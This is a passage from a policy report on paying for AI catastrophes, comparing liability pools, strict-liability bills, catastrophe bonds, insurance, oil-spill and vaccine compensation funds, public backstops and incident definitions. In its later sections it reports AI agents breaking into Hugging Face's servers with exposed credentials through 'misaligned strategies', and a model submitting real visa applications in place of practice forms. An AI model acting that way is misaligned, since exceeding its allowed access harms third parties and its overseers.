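Under Friedman's scheme, a fixed formula sets the competitors' shares, regardless of their own conduct in the accident. But a court must first hold the original developer liable, which in many places would require proof of fault. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

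He argues that the formula would reward safety because a safer company would owe less. But the inputs he lists mostly measure size, so a careful large company would pay more than a reckless small one. To reward care, a formula would have to include something such as inspection results, which somebody would have to judge.

The stronger incentive is for developers to monitor each other. In the earlier example, each competitor would save $100 million a year if the developer bought the safety measure. Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools and agree on outside audits, and he suggests an antitrust exemption to let them do so legally. The exemption would need clear limits, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

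Friedman's simplest protection against moral hazard is to make competitors pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous foreign rival buy up its staff and technology. Competitors could instead start paying once losses exceed a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans to the developer. In the arithmetic above, making competitors pay sooner weakened the developer's incentive to prevent incidents. Loans restore that incentive only if the developer survives long enough to repay them.

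### A model bill that divides the loss by cause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but it leaves out both the pool and the insurance. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. It would apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, a threshold each state could change. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design.

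Cloud providers, universities, and businesses that use or resell a model would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The bill would void contracts that pass a developer's liability to its customers. It sets no limit on liability.

Several developers may have worked on the same model, because companies often modify each other's models. Victims could collect the whole loss from any frontier developer among them, and that company could then recover part of it from the others. A court would set each company's share based on how much it had contributed to the model's dangerous abilities and to the way the model was deployed, and on how closely its work was connected to the harm.

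Suppose a court attributes 60% of a $5 billion loss to the company that trained the model and 40% to the company that modified it. They owe $3 billion and $2 billion. If the second company is bankrupt, the first pays all $5 billion. The agreed criteria divide the loss by cause, regardless of fault, so a careful developer that supplied most of the model's dangerous ability would pay more than a careless one that made a small change.

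The bill could also help victims abroad, because it would apply if the harm reached the state's residents or if people could buy or use the model in that state. A hospital in Melbourne might be able to sue in California over a model on sale there, although American courts might not let a state's law reach so far. The Medicare breach would not have qualified, because the harm was much too small.

The bill's main weakness is that it does not require developers to hold insurance or other security. The developer with $20 billion would still have no financial reason to buy the $300 million safety measure.

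### Selling the risk to investors

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them interest each year, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

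Reti and Weil estimate that bond investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would demand a return of 10% to 14% a year, which is the 2% expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million in bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

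Each developer's payment would depend partly on an independent safety rating, which Reti and Weil call a Catastrophic Risk Index. A formula would therefore set the price without a finding of fault. Whether anyone must prove liability before the money is paid out depends on the trigger. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is faster but hard to define well. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which avoids arguments about blame but spreads the cost of one company's failure over the others.

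The developers would pay five to seven times what they expected to get back, which is a high price for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Investors would also lose money at a bad moment, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably lower AI share prices. Trout and colleagues add that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. They also doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the risk, since developers know far more about it than investors do.

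### One loss under the four designs

In the first section's hypothetical case, an AI system caused $2 billion of losses in six countries, and its developer could pay $600 million. The table assumes that courts hold the developer liable and that every victim can claim. It also assumes that Trout's compulsory policy is large enough, that Friedman's competitors can pay, and that the bond is worth $500 million.

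| Design | Developer pays | Other private money | Left for victims or governments | How firms' shares are set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's compulsory insurance | Premiums beforehand | $2 billion from insurers | Nothing | Insurers price each firm's risk |
| Friedman's shared liability | $600 million | $1.4 billion from competitors | Nothing | Fixed formula |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | $600 million | Nothing, unless another developer is in the chain | $1.4 billion | Contribution to the cause |
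| Reti and Weil's bonds | $600 million | $500 million from investors | $900 million | Safety rating sets the price |

The first two designs leave governments with no losses to divide, but only if insurers or competitors have enough money to cover them. All four designs also work only if victims in six countries can use them. A pool that Congress created might pay only Americans, and Friedman's article does not discuss foreign victims.

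### Whether insurers make companies safer

Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and press for stricter rules. He tested this idea against other industries in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), using case studies and economic theory. American car insurers, for example, paid for a research institute that developed safer technology and published crash ratings. In other industries, insurers charged too little to win customers, or taught policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

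Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm only where companies are already careless for some other reason, such as being unable to pay the damages they would owe, racing their competitors or being overconfident. Insurance helps most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, and less with products that injure a company's own customers, who have their own reasons to avoid unsafe products. One of his examples, published about six months before OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems, was an AI model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes.

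The best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from environmental damage. Trout cites two studies that found companies behaving as the theory predicts. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on oil and gas drilling, also found that compulsory insurance helped. Trout does not estimate how large the effect would be for AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

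For AI, he recommends a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company it owns. A captive leaves the risk with the developer, so nobody outside the company has a reason to check its work. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives.

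The history of cyber insurance is the strongest evidence against relying on insurers. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, described by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements unevenly, and paid ransoms that may have encouraged more attacks. A single AI insurer would not face this competition, but it could overcharge, and no rival would correct it if it misjudged the danger. Insurers also struggle to control criminals who misuse a model, and such misuse is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

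### How much cover AI companies can buy

None of the insurance designs would work today at the scale their supporters have in mind. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.15% of Trout's $200 billion. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of one such insurer said cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". People who sell AI insurance have an interest in large estimates, but nobody in the story contradicts them about the shortage.

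Ordinary business insurance may also come to cover less. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 American states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

Insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because many losses could happen at once. House fires mostly happen independently, so the premiums from thousands of homes pay for the few that burn. But according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business AI systems, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

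Anthropic warned in the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026 that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but it matches what brokers report. Insurance has already failed to fully cover one Anthropic loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

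Developers can also pay from their own money. Investors expect to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the company could raise a great deal by selling shares. But the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. A disaster that left it owing $100 billion would also cut its share price, and probably those of its competitors. Friedman's pool might therefore have the least money when victims needed it most.

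American insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They expect private markets to handle catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions, with some strain. Beyond that, they think governments would have to provide most of the money.

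### Foreign, open-weight and bankrupt developers

A developer with no assets in the victim's country can ignore a judgment there, however strict the law. Compulsory insurance helps, because a government can demand proof of it before a company does business. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. A country could likewise refuse to let uninsured developers sell access to their models. This would not affect a developer that did no business there, even if its model broke into a local hospital's systems.

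Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still. The developer cannot switch off the copies, an insurer cannot monitor them, and the person running one may have no money. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, the company that released the model would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the model caused. That would matter to an American company, but a foreign one could release a model without entering the American market. Friedman's pool would not cover the loss unless the law made the foreign developer a member, and American companies would object to paying for a rival that contributed nothing.

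Bankruptcy is easier to plan for. An insurer still has to pay if its customer fails, and a separate entity holds the money behind a catastrophe bond. Under Friedman's proposal, the developer's competitors would pay because the developer could not.

Trout's legal limit raises a different problem when an incident has victims in several countries. If Congress limited a developer's liability to $200 billion, an Australian court would not have to apply that limit to a claim under Australian law. The insurer could then face further claims in every country where the model did damage, and would not know the most it might have to pay. The nuclear treaties avoid this by sending all claims to one country's courts. AI firms could pay first under a similar rule, but only governments could agree on it.

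## The case for a standing fund with public money behind it

Making AI firms pay first works best when someone can find the responsible firm, take it to court and collect. Supporters of a standing fund want to spare victims those steps. A victim would claim from the fund, whose staff would check the loss and pay it. The fund would then recover the money from others under rules that governments had agreed in advance. Governments could also add a backstop of public money for when private sources run out.

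Two international schemes already pay victims in roughly this way, one for oil spills and the other for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines.

### A spill with no known owner

In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized and sank off Tobago, spilling about 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and nearly two years later investigators had not established who owned it or where it was registered. Angola arrested the tug involved a few months after the spill, but the tug escaped that November and was still missing at the end of 2025.

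The fishermen of Tobago had nobody to sue, so they claimed from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds). By the end of 2025, the IOPC Funds had paid 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$6.5 million) and were still assessing about a third of the 357 claims, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The funds began work in 1978 and have since paid £823 million. The shipowner, who must carry insurance, pays first and is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. If the owner's money is not enough, or no owner can be found, the 1992 Fund pays up to its own limit. It has 123 member states, 34 of which also belong to a Supplementary Fund that raises the total available for one spill to about US$1 billion. The United States only observes the meetings, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong, so the system operates without two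 of the world's largest oil importers.

The *Gulfstream* is the closest shipping parallel to an AI agent of unknown origin. For five days in July 2026 the public did not know whose models had broken into Hugging Face, and it may never be possible to trace the person running a downloaded model. A fund can pay in those cases because it only has to establish that it covers that kind of loss.

### Charging companies by the tonne

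The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. After a large spill, government delegates estimate how much the fund will need, then divide it by all the oil that such companies received in the member states during the year before the spill to get a charge per tonne (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments agreed on this formula decades ago, but nobody knows the amount due until after a spill.

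On 14 June 2024 a dredger struck the tanker *Marine Honour* at a terminal in Singapore, and about 400 cubic metres of fuel oil escaped. The law made the tanker's owner liable, even though the dredger had hit the tanker. The owner's insurer could limit its payments to S$8 million, and the fund covers further claims up to about S$355 million, according to Malay Mail (2025). By the end of 2025 victims had filed 592 claims for about S$73 million, and the fund had paid S$30.4 million.

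The delegates charged companies £30 million for this spill in the first year and £15 million in the second. Companies had received about 1.44 billion tonnes of oil in 2023, so the second charge came to just over a penny a tonne. A refiner that had received 10 million tonnes paid £199,454 in the first year and owed £104,126 in the second.

The spill also crossed into Malaysia, where 137 fishers claimed a total of RM609,762, or about RM4,450 each. Claims that small would hardly be worth a lawsuit in a foreign court, but the fishers could file with the same claims office as everyone else.

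Investigators found that the dredger's crew had failed to drop its anchors and communicated badly during a handover, and four of them were fined for negligence. The standing fund plans to recover part of its spending from a S$32 million liability fund that the dredger's owner and insurer set up. It can argue about fault for years if necessary, because the victims' compensation does not depend on the outcome.

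The levy also determines each country's contribution. The table breaks down the £8 million that companies owed by March 2026 for the fund's running costs and smaller claims.

| Where the companies are | Oil received by sea in 2024 | Their part of the £8 million |
|---|---|---|
| India | 246.2 million tonnes | £1.36 million |
| Japan | 141.7 million tonnes | £0.78 million |
| South Korea | 140.1 million tonnes | £0.78 million |
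| Italy | 99.0 million tonnes | £0.55 million |
| Trinidad and Tobago | None that counts | Nothing |

Governments do not negotiate these shares after a spill, and they do not pay them unless they have volunteered to. The Supplementary Fund is a partial exception. It treats every member as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year, so landlocked Hungary and Slovakia would owe a small sum. Its treaty also had a temporary ceiling, which limited Japan's companies together to 20% of the charge, although Japan reported almost 32% of the oil in 2006. Companies in other countries made up the difference, whereas under the worldwide nuclear treaty the fund shrinks when a ceiling applies.

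The levy is based on the oil each company landed in the year before the spill, so no company can reduce its bill by landing less afterwards. Using old accounts protects a bank formula in much the same way. The delegates can estimate high because the fund returns any surplus. After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, they charged £118 million and eventually gave back £51.2 million.

The levy's weakness is that it does not reward care. A refiner that hires only the safest tankers pays the same per tonne as one that hires the cheapest. Any financial pressure for safety has to come from the shipowner's own share of the liability, which can be small. The owner of the *Terranova*, a small tanker that sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, could limit its liability to 4.5 million SDRs. Under a voluntary industry agreement, the owner and its insurer will reimburse the fund for compensation above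 that limit, bringing their total contribution to as much as 20 million SDRs.

### Where the oil funds are slow or fall short

The funds can handle large numbers of claims. After the *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, a claims office that the fund ran with the ship's insurer registered 40,842 claims, mostly from fishing communities. By the end of 2025, about 90% of those claims had led to a payment.

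Compensation went much less well after the *Hebei Spirit* spill. In December 2007 a drifting barge crane hit the tanker off South Korea, spilling 11,000 tonnes of oil. Treaty law limited the money from the owner and the fund together to 321.6 billion won, according to IOPC Funds (2013), while government agencies alone were claiming 611.7 billion. The agencies agreed to be paid last, after fishermen and businesses. TradeWinds reported the last payments about 12 years after the spill and put the compensation at 432.9 billion won. The Korean state presumably paid most of the roughly 111 billion above the limit. South Korea joined the Supplementary Fund in 2010.

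Governments can provide modest public backing by agreeing to have their own claims paid last, and an AI agreement could copy this arrangement cheaply. Services Australia and a small clinic might both have claims after the same incident, but the agency can wait much longer for its money.

Disputes over definitions also cause delay. The fund covers only spills of certain oils from a "ship" as the treaty defines it. When the *Bow Jubail* hit a jetty in Rotterdam in 2018, it was carrying no oil as cargo, and Dutch courts took almost five years to decide whether it counted as a ship. By the end of 2025 the fund had paid 19 of 44 claims. Deciding what counts as an "AI incident" could certainly take as long.

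The oil fund has had little trouble collecting its money. By September 2023 only 0.25% of all its charges were outstanding, according to the Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023). But the fund can bill only the companies it knows about. At the end of 2025, 30 member states owed it reports on who had received oil, and the Dominican Republic had sent none since 1998. In 2023 the delegates decided that the fund could send bills based on estimates. They had already decided to hold back payments to the public authorities of a state that is two or more years behind on its reports, although the fund still pays private victims there.

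The fund also had the unusually simple task of counting tonnes of oil. In 1996 governments adopted a similar convention for chemicals and other hazardous cargo, and they revised it in 2010. It is still not in force, though the funds' director expects it to be in 2027. One difficulty was getting governments to report many different kinds of cargo. AI services are varied, more like chemicals than crude oil, which suggests that an AI levy would need a measure as simple as the tonne.

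### Vaccine injuries without proof of fault

COVAX, an international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, mostly to poorer countries, faced a problem that AI may also create. Manufacturers were selling a new product very quickly and wanted protection from lawsuits. Health Policy Watch reported that countries that joined had to indemnify the manufacturers, meaning they promised to cover the companies' legal costs and damages. Health ministries with almost no money to spare could have had to pay for a few hundred serious injuries.

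The answer was a fund for 92 low- and middle-income economies. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes its rules in WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*. Anyone who died or suffered permanent impairment because of a COVAX vaccine was eligible, without proof that anyone had been careless. Applicants send in medical evidence free of charge, and a panel of nurses employed for the purpose by a private administrator assesses it. The payment follows a formula:

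GDP per person in the claimant's country × 12 × a harm factor between 0.1 and 1.5

In a country where GDP per person is $2,000, the payment therefore runs from $2,400 for a minor lasting impairment to $36,000 for the most severe. Where GDP per person is $6,000, the maximum is $108,000. Patients also receive $100 for each day in hospital, for up to 60 days. WHO defends the formula as reflecting the cost of living. It is quick to apply, but it would work badly for most AI losses, because the cost of a hospital's destroyed records has little to do with average incomes.

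COVAX collected money to compensate people for vaccine injuries before those injuries happened. Health Policy Watch reported a plan to add 10 US cents to the price of every dose, which would raise $100 million from a billion doses. WHO says that donors supplied the capital. Both accounts can be true if donors paid the levy as part of the vaccine price, which seems likely. European Pharmaceutical Review reported that a $150 million insurance programme backed the fund.

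It is unclear how many people the scheme has paid. The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* could not establish whether the scheme publishes an annual report with claims and payments. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a 2024 report to Congress that drew on interviews with the scheme's officials, sets out the deadlines and benefits but gives no totals. Applications close on 30 June 2027. The oil funds publish what they have paid for each ship. Without similar figures for this scheme, the first international one of its kind, it is impossible to judge whether it has worked.

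A separate American programme shows how slow compensation can be even when nobody has to prove fault. It received 13,333 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2024). By June 2024 officials had decided about a quarter of all claims it had ever received, and found 92 people eligible. A full decision took 24 months on average. The agency had too few staff, and applicants had to show that a vaccine or drug had directly caused the injury.

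An AI fund would face the same difficulty. It could drop the question of whether a developer was careless, but someone would still have to establish that a model caused the loss, rather than an ordinary hacker or a failing disk. The American agency began drafting a table of injuries that it would presume a vaccine had caused. An AI fund could likewise presume causation for, say, any organisation whose systems a known runaway agent had entered during a given week.

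The COVAX scheme also makes claimants choose between the fund and the courts, a choice oil spill victims don't face. Closing the courts to victims of AI incidents would remove whatever pressure lawsuits put on developers. To preserve that pressure, a fund could pay victims and take over their claims.

### What AI proposals say about a fund

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a January 2026 paper by Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics, compares vaccine compensation, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the nuclear treaties as models for AI. Tran sorts risks by how complicated they are and how quickly they need a response. Errors by a customer-service chatbot are fairly simple and need a quick response, so private insurers can cover them. A nuclear accident is also fairly simple, but its effects last for decades. A financial crash is complicated and fast, and environmental damage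 is complicated and slow. AI can cause harm of all four kinds, so Tran expects any workable system to combine several arrangements, including strict liability, pooled funds and risk-sharing between states.

Tran is more sympathetic to no-fault compensation than to public funding. Vaccination protects everyone, so it makes sense for the public to pay for the few people it injures. Private companies mostly develop AI for profit, so the case for taxpayers backing them is weaker. Tran would accept state backing where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it, as when it deploys a system itself or develops one with a company.

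The IMF fits this comparison less well than the other two because it expects governments to repay the money it lends. It could be a model for a backstop, but not for compensation. Tran also suggests that slow government action after an AI incident may do less damage than delay in a pandemic or a financial crisis. That is plausible for the Medicare breach, but not for an agent that is still spreading.

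The paper "does not propose a specific institutional design", partly because rivalry between the major powers makes a binding agreement unlikely. It also gives no formula for dividing contributions.

The best-known proposals for AI treaties are mainly about preventing harm. In 2024 a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which would state shared goals and leave the details to later protocols. One of those protocols could cover compensation. The conditional AI safety treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam has promoted since 2024, would require audits of the largest training runs and let safety institutes stop dangerous ones. Neither is a plan for paying victims, and no AI proposal published so far appears to set a formula for dividing the cost between states.

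A fund on the oil model could do without a standing reserve, at least at first, by charging large customers after an incident. In the hypothetical $2 billion incident, the developer pays $600 million, leaving $1.4 billion uncovered. Suppose that large customers in the member countries had spent $700 billion on AI services in the year before. A levy of 0.2% would cover the rest, and a company that had spent $50 million would owe $100,000. Charging customers is safer than charging the other developers because there are thousands of customers, most in other lines of business, so one disaster is unlikely to ruin them all. Their own governments can also make them pay, so the levy would work even if the developer's home country stayed out.

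The customers would rightly object that they had done nothing wrong, and the oil refiners could say the same. The usual answer is that those who benefit from a risky trade should pay for its accidents, although that is easier to accept when the charge is a penny a tonne.

### Who wants a public backstop

A levy takes months to collect and may not raise enough. The dispute over public money is partly about who should pay in the meantime and cover any shortfall.

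In November 2025 Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the American government to become AI's insurer of last resort. OpenAI's finance chief had just used the word "backstop" about loans for computer chips, and critics accused the company of wanting a bailout. Altman then said he had meant catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and added that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies.

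By July 2026 some insurers were asking for more than that. Trout and colleagues list government backstops, catastrophe bonds and an insurer owned by the developers as ways to cover society-wide disasters. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and large insurers, although not all contributors endorse every claim. Those companies would gain from a backstop, which is a reason to look closely at the argument.

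They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers responded by cancelling cover everywhere. They point to the attack of 11 September 2001, after which insurers dropped terrorism cover, some building projects stalled and airlines struggled to fly. If they are right, a backstop would not only move money from taxpayers to victims but also prevent further losses, as a bank rescue does, and governments have a shared interest in paying for it.

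The argument supports a promise to insurers about their future losses, because such a promise keeps them selling cover. It gives much less support to compensating people who have already been hurt. The figure of several trillion dollars is the worst case in a report that argues for more AI insurance.

In 2002, Congress promised to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Under the current terms, an insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums, plus 20% of anything above that. The government pays the other 80% of the excess, with a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme. An insurer therefore still bears part of the loss when a careless customer makes a claim, but it pays nothing in advance for the government's promise.

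### Private profits and public losses

The main objection to a backstop, which Tran sets out, is that it would make the public bear the losses while companies kept the profits. It could also make developers careless, and it might tempt governments to compete for AI companies by offering weaker rules.

We can test this with the developer that has $20 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss. If the government promises to pay the $80 billion that the developer cannot, the promise costs taxpayers an average of $800 million a year. The developer still stands to lose $20 billion, so its reason to be careful has not changed. The victims gain, because they would otherwise have gone without that money. The developer gains only if the public money starts earlier. If its liability were limited to $5 billion, for example, the government would also pay $15 billion that the company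 could have paid itself.

The objection is therefore strongest against a backstop that starts paying at too low a level of loss. It also partly applies when the developer has already paid all it can, because a government could have charged for the risk beforehand. In this example, a yearly fee of $800 million would remove the subsidy.

The promise also gives the government a financial reason to insist on safety. The $300 million safety measure, which the developer had no reason to buy for itself, would save taxpayers $400 million a year. A government that has agreed to pay $80 billion therefore has good reason to make the measure a condition of its promise and to send inspectors. It may not do so in practice, given economists' doubts about national bank supervisors.

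A backstop can also be temporary. The American nuclear scheme began with a layer of government money, which Congress phased out from 1975 as the industry grew large enough to cover itself.

### Getting the money back

Supporters of a backstop reply that taxpayers need not lose money, because the government can recover its spending afterwards through a levy on the industry. The American record suggests that recovery depends on when the law is written.

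When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, regulators protected all their depositors, and the law already required regulators to recover the cost from other banks. They set out to collect about $16 billion from roughly 110 of the largest banks, in quarterly payments over two years. In the 2008 crisis, by contrast, Congress only required the president to propose a way to recover any losses on the bank rescue programme. By 2010 many banks had repaid their own rescue money, and President Obama proposed a fee on large banks to cover the remaining losses, but Congress never passed it.

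The terrorism programme has a stricter levy than either. In some circumstances the government must use a surcharge on business insurance policies to collect 140% of what it is owed, though it has never had to do so.

Even a levy that is already law could be hard to collect after an AI disaster. Suppose governments advance $80 billion and recover it over ten years at 4% interest. The industry would owe about $9.9 billion a year. On AI spending of $700 billion, that is a levy of 1.4%, but if the disaster halved spending, the rate would have to double to 2.8%. Customers and shareholders of the surviving companies would pay it, while the shareholders who had profited from the failed developer would pay nothing more. Collecting a yearly fee beforehand avoids this, because the responsible company pays its share while it is still in business. The drawbacks are that a lot of money sits idle and that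 the fund will be too small if the disaster comes early.

Recovering the money is harder still when the country that pays is not the developer's home. If Australia compensated its own hospitals for damage caused by an American model, it could tax AI sales in Australia to recover the money. Developers would probably pass much of that tax on to Australian customers, who would then be paying for harm done to Australian hospitals. A levy across all member countries would spread the cost, as the oil levy did when companies in India and Italy helped to compensate the fishermen of Tobago.

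The governments would still have to decide how much each lends while the levy comes in, and who takes the loss if it falls short. If they advance the missing $1.4 billion and the levy recovers 90% of it, only $140 million would be left, but they would still need a contribution key to divide it.

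## What the shares should be based on, with one loss divided several ways

Governments cannot divide a loss until they agree that an AI system caused it and how large it is. Under agreed criteria, a tribunal must then determine who was at fault, and critics doubt that anyone can trace fault through an AI system. A formula instead requires reliable figures for its contribution key, and critics doubt that AI has any quantity as easy to count as tonnes of oil. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both criticisms.

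### What counts as an AI incident

The broadest definitions of an AI incident come from organisations that collect incidents to learn from them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses a separate term, AI hazard, for circumstances that could plausibly lead to such an event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near misses and unverified claims, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts.

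*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident affects which events people monitor and investigate. In a cost-sharing agreement, it would also determine who gets paid. Engineers can learn a lot from near misses, but these leave little to compensate. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. A database should record that episode, but there is no need for a formula to divide its cost.

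Lawmakers require companies to report a narrower set of incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), losing control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. Property damage alone generally has to exceed $1 billion from a single incident to count. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds but gives companies 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

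The Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on a rule's wording. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

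A threshold like California's would cause problems if it decided who gets compensation. Suppose an agreement paid nothing for losses up to $1 billion but covered the entire loss above that point. Victims who had lost $990 million together would get nothing, so they would have a strong incentive to find another $11 million of damage. The nuclear treaties avoid this because each layer of compensation covers only the part of the loss that exceeds the layer below.

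Governments would also have to decide when several losses make up one incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of reporting criteria on ten cases. In one, users made sexual images of real people with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, but millions of them together rank as a severe one. California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding such harms together, whereas European rules for the financial sector require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

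If a flaw in one model costs 30 companies $50 million each, a rule that groups losses by root cause would treat them as one $1.5 billion incident, which is over California's threshold. Without such a rule, there would be 30 incidents, each far below the threshold. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that even the two best-known public databases sometimes group related events under one heading, so their entries are not an exact count of incidents. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account that puts the number of incidents similar to the Hugging Face breach in the tens of thousands.

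Some harms never become incidents. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, because it has no start date and no single event to investigate. The nuclear and oil formulas use figures from the year before the accident, so they would not work for a harm with no date. A tribunal would struggle too, because it could not say whether a particular person would have fallen ill without the chatbot.

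An international agreement could borrow little from existing national law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on reporting serious incidents in twenty places outside the leading AI powers. Of 105 entries, 27 were rules that required or recommended reporting, and the other 78 recorded that a rule was missing. Only two of Australia's 45 AI provisions concerned serious incidents.

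### Tracing the cause

OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July 2026. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that by the time OpenAI told it, Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was behind the attack. Neither Hugging Face, which had its own security experts, nor OpenAI, which had the logs, could identify the attacker in the first week.

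Identifying the developer was easier than deciding what had caused the loss. OpenAI first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning methods their developers did not intend, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A tribunal ruling in July might have blamed the engineers who built the test environment, while one ruling in September might have blamed the way the company trained its models. The agents had also used Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, so a tribunal would have had to decide how much Hugging Face contributed to its own loss.

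That incident involved one developer testing its own models, but tracing gets harder when several companies have worked on a product. In an example from *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong advice. The developer knows how the model behaves, but only the local company sees what happens to patients. The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses usually stop such companies from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other. A tribunal dividing the cost between states would have to decide whether American or local officials should have caught the problem.

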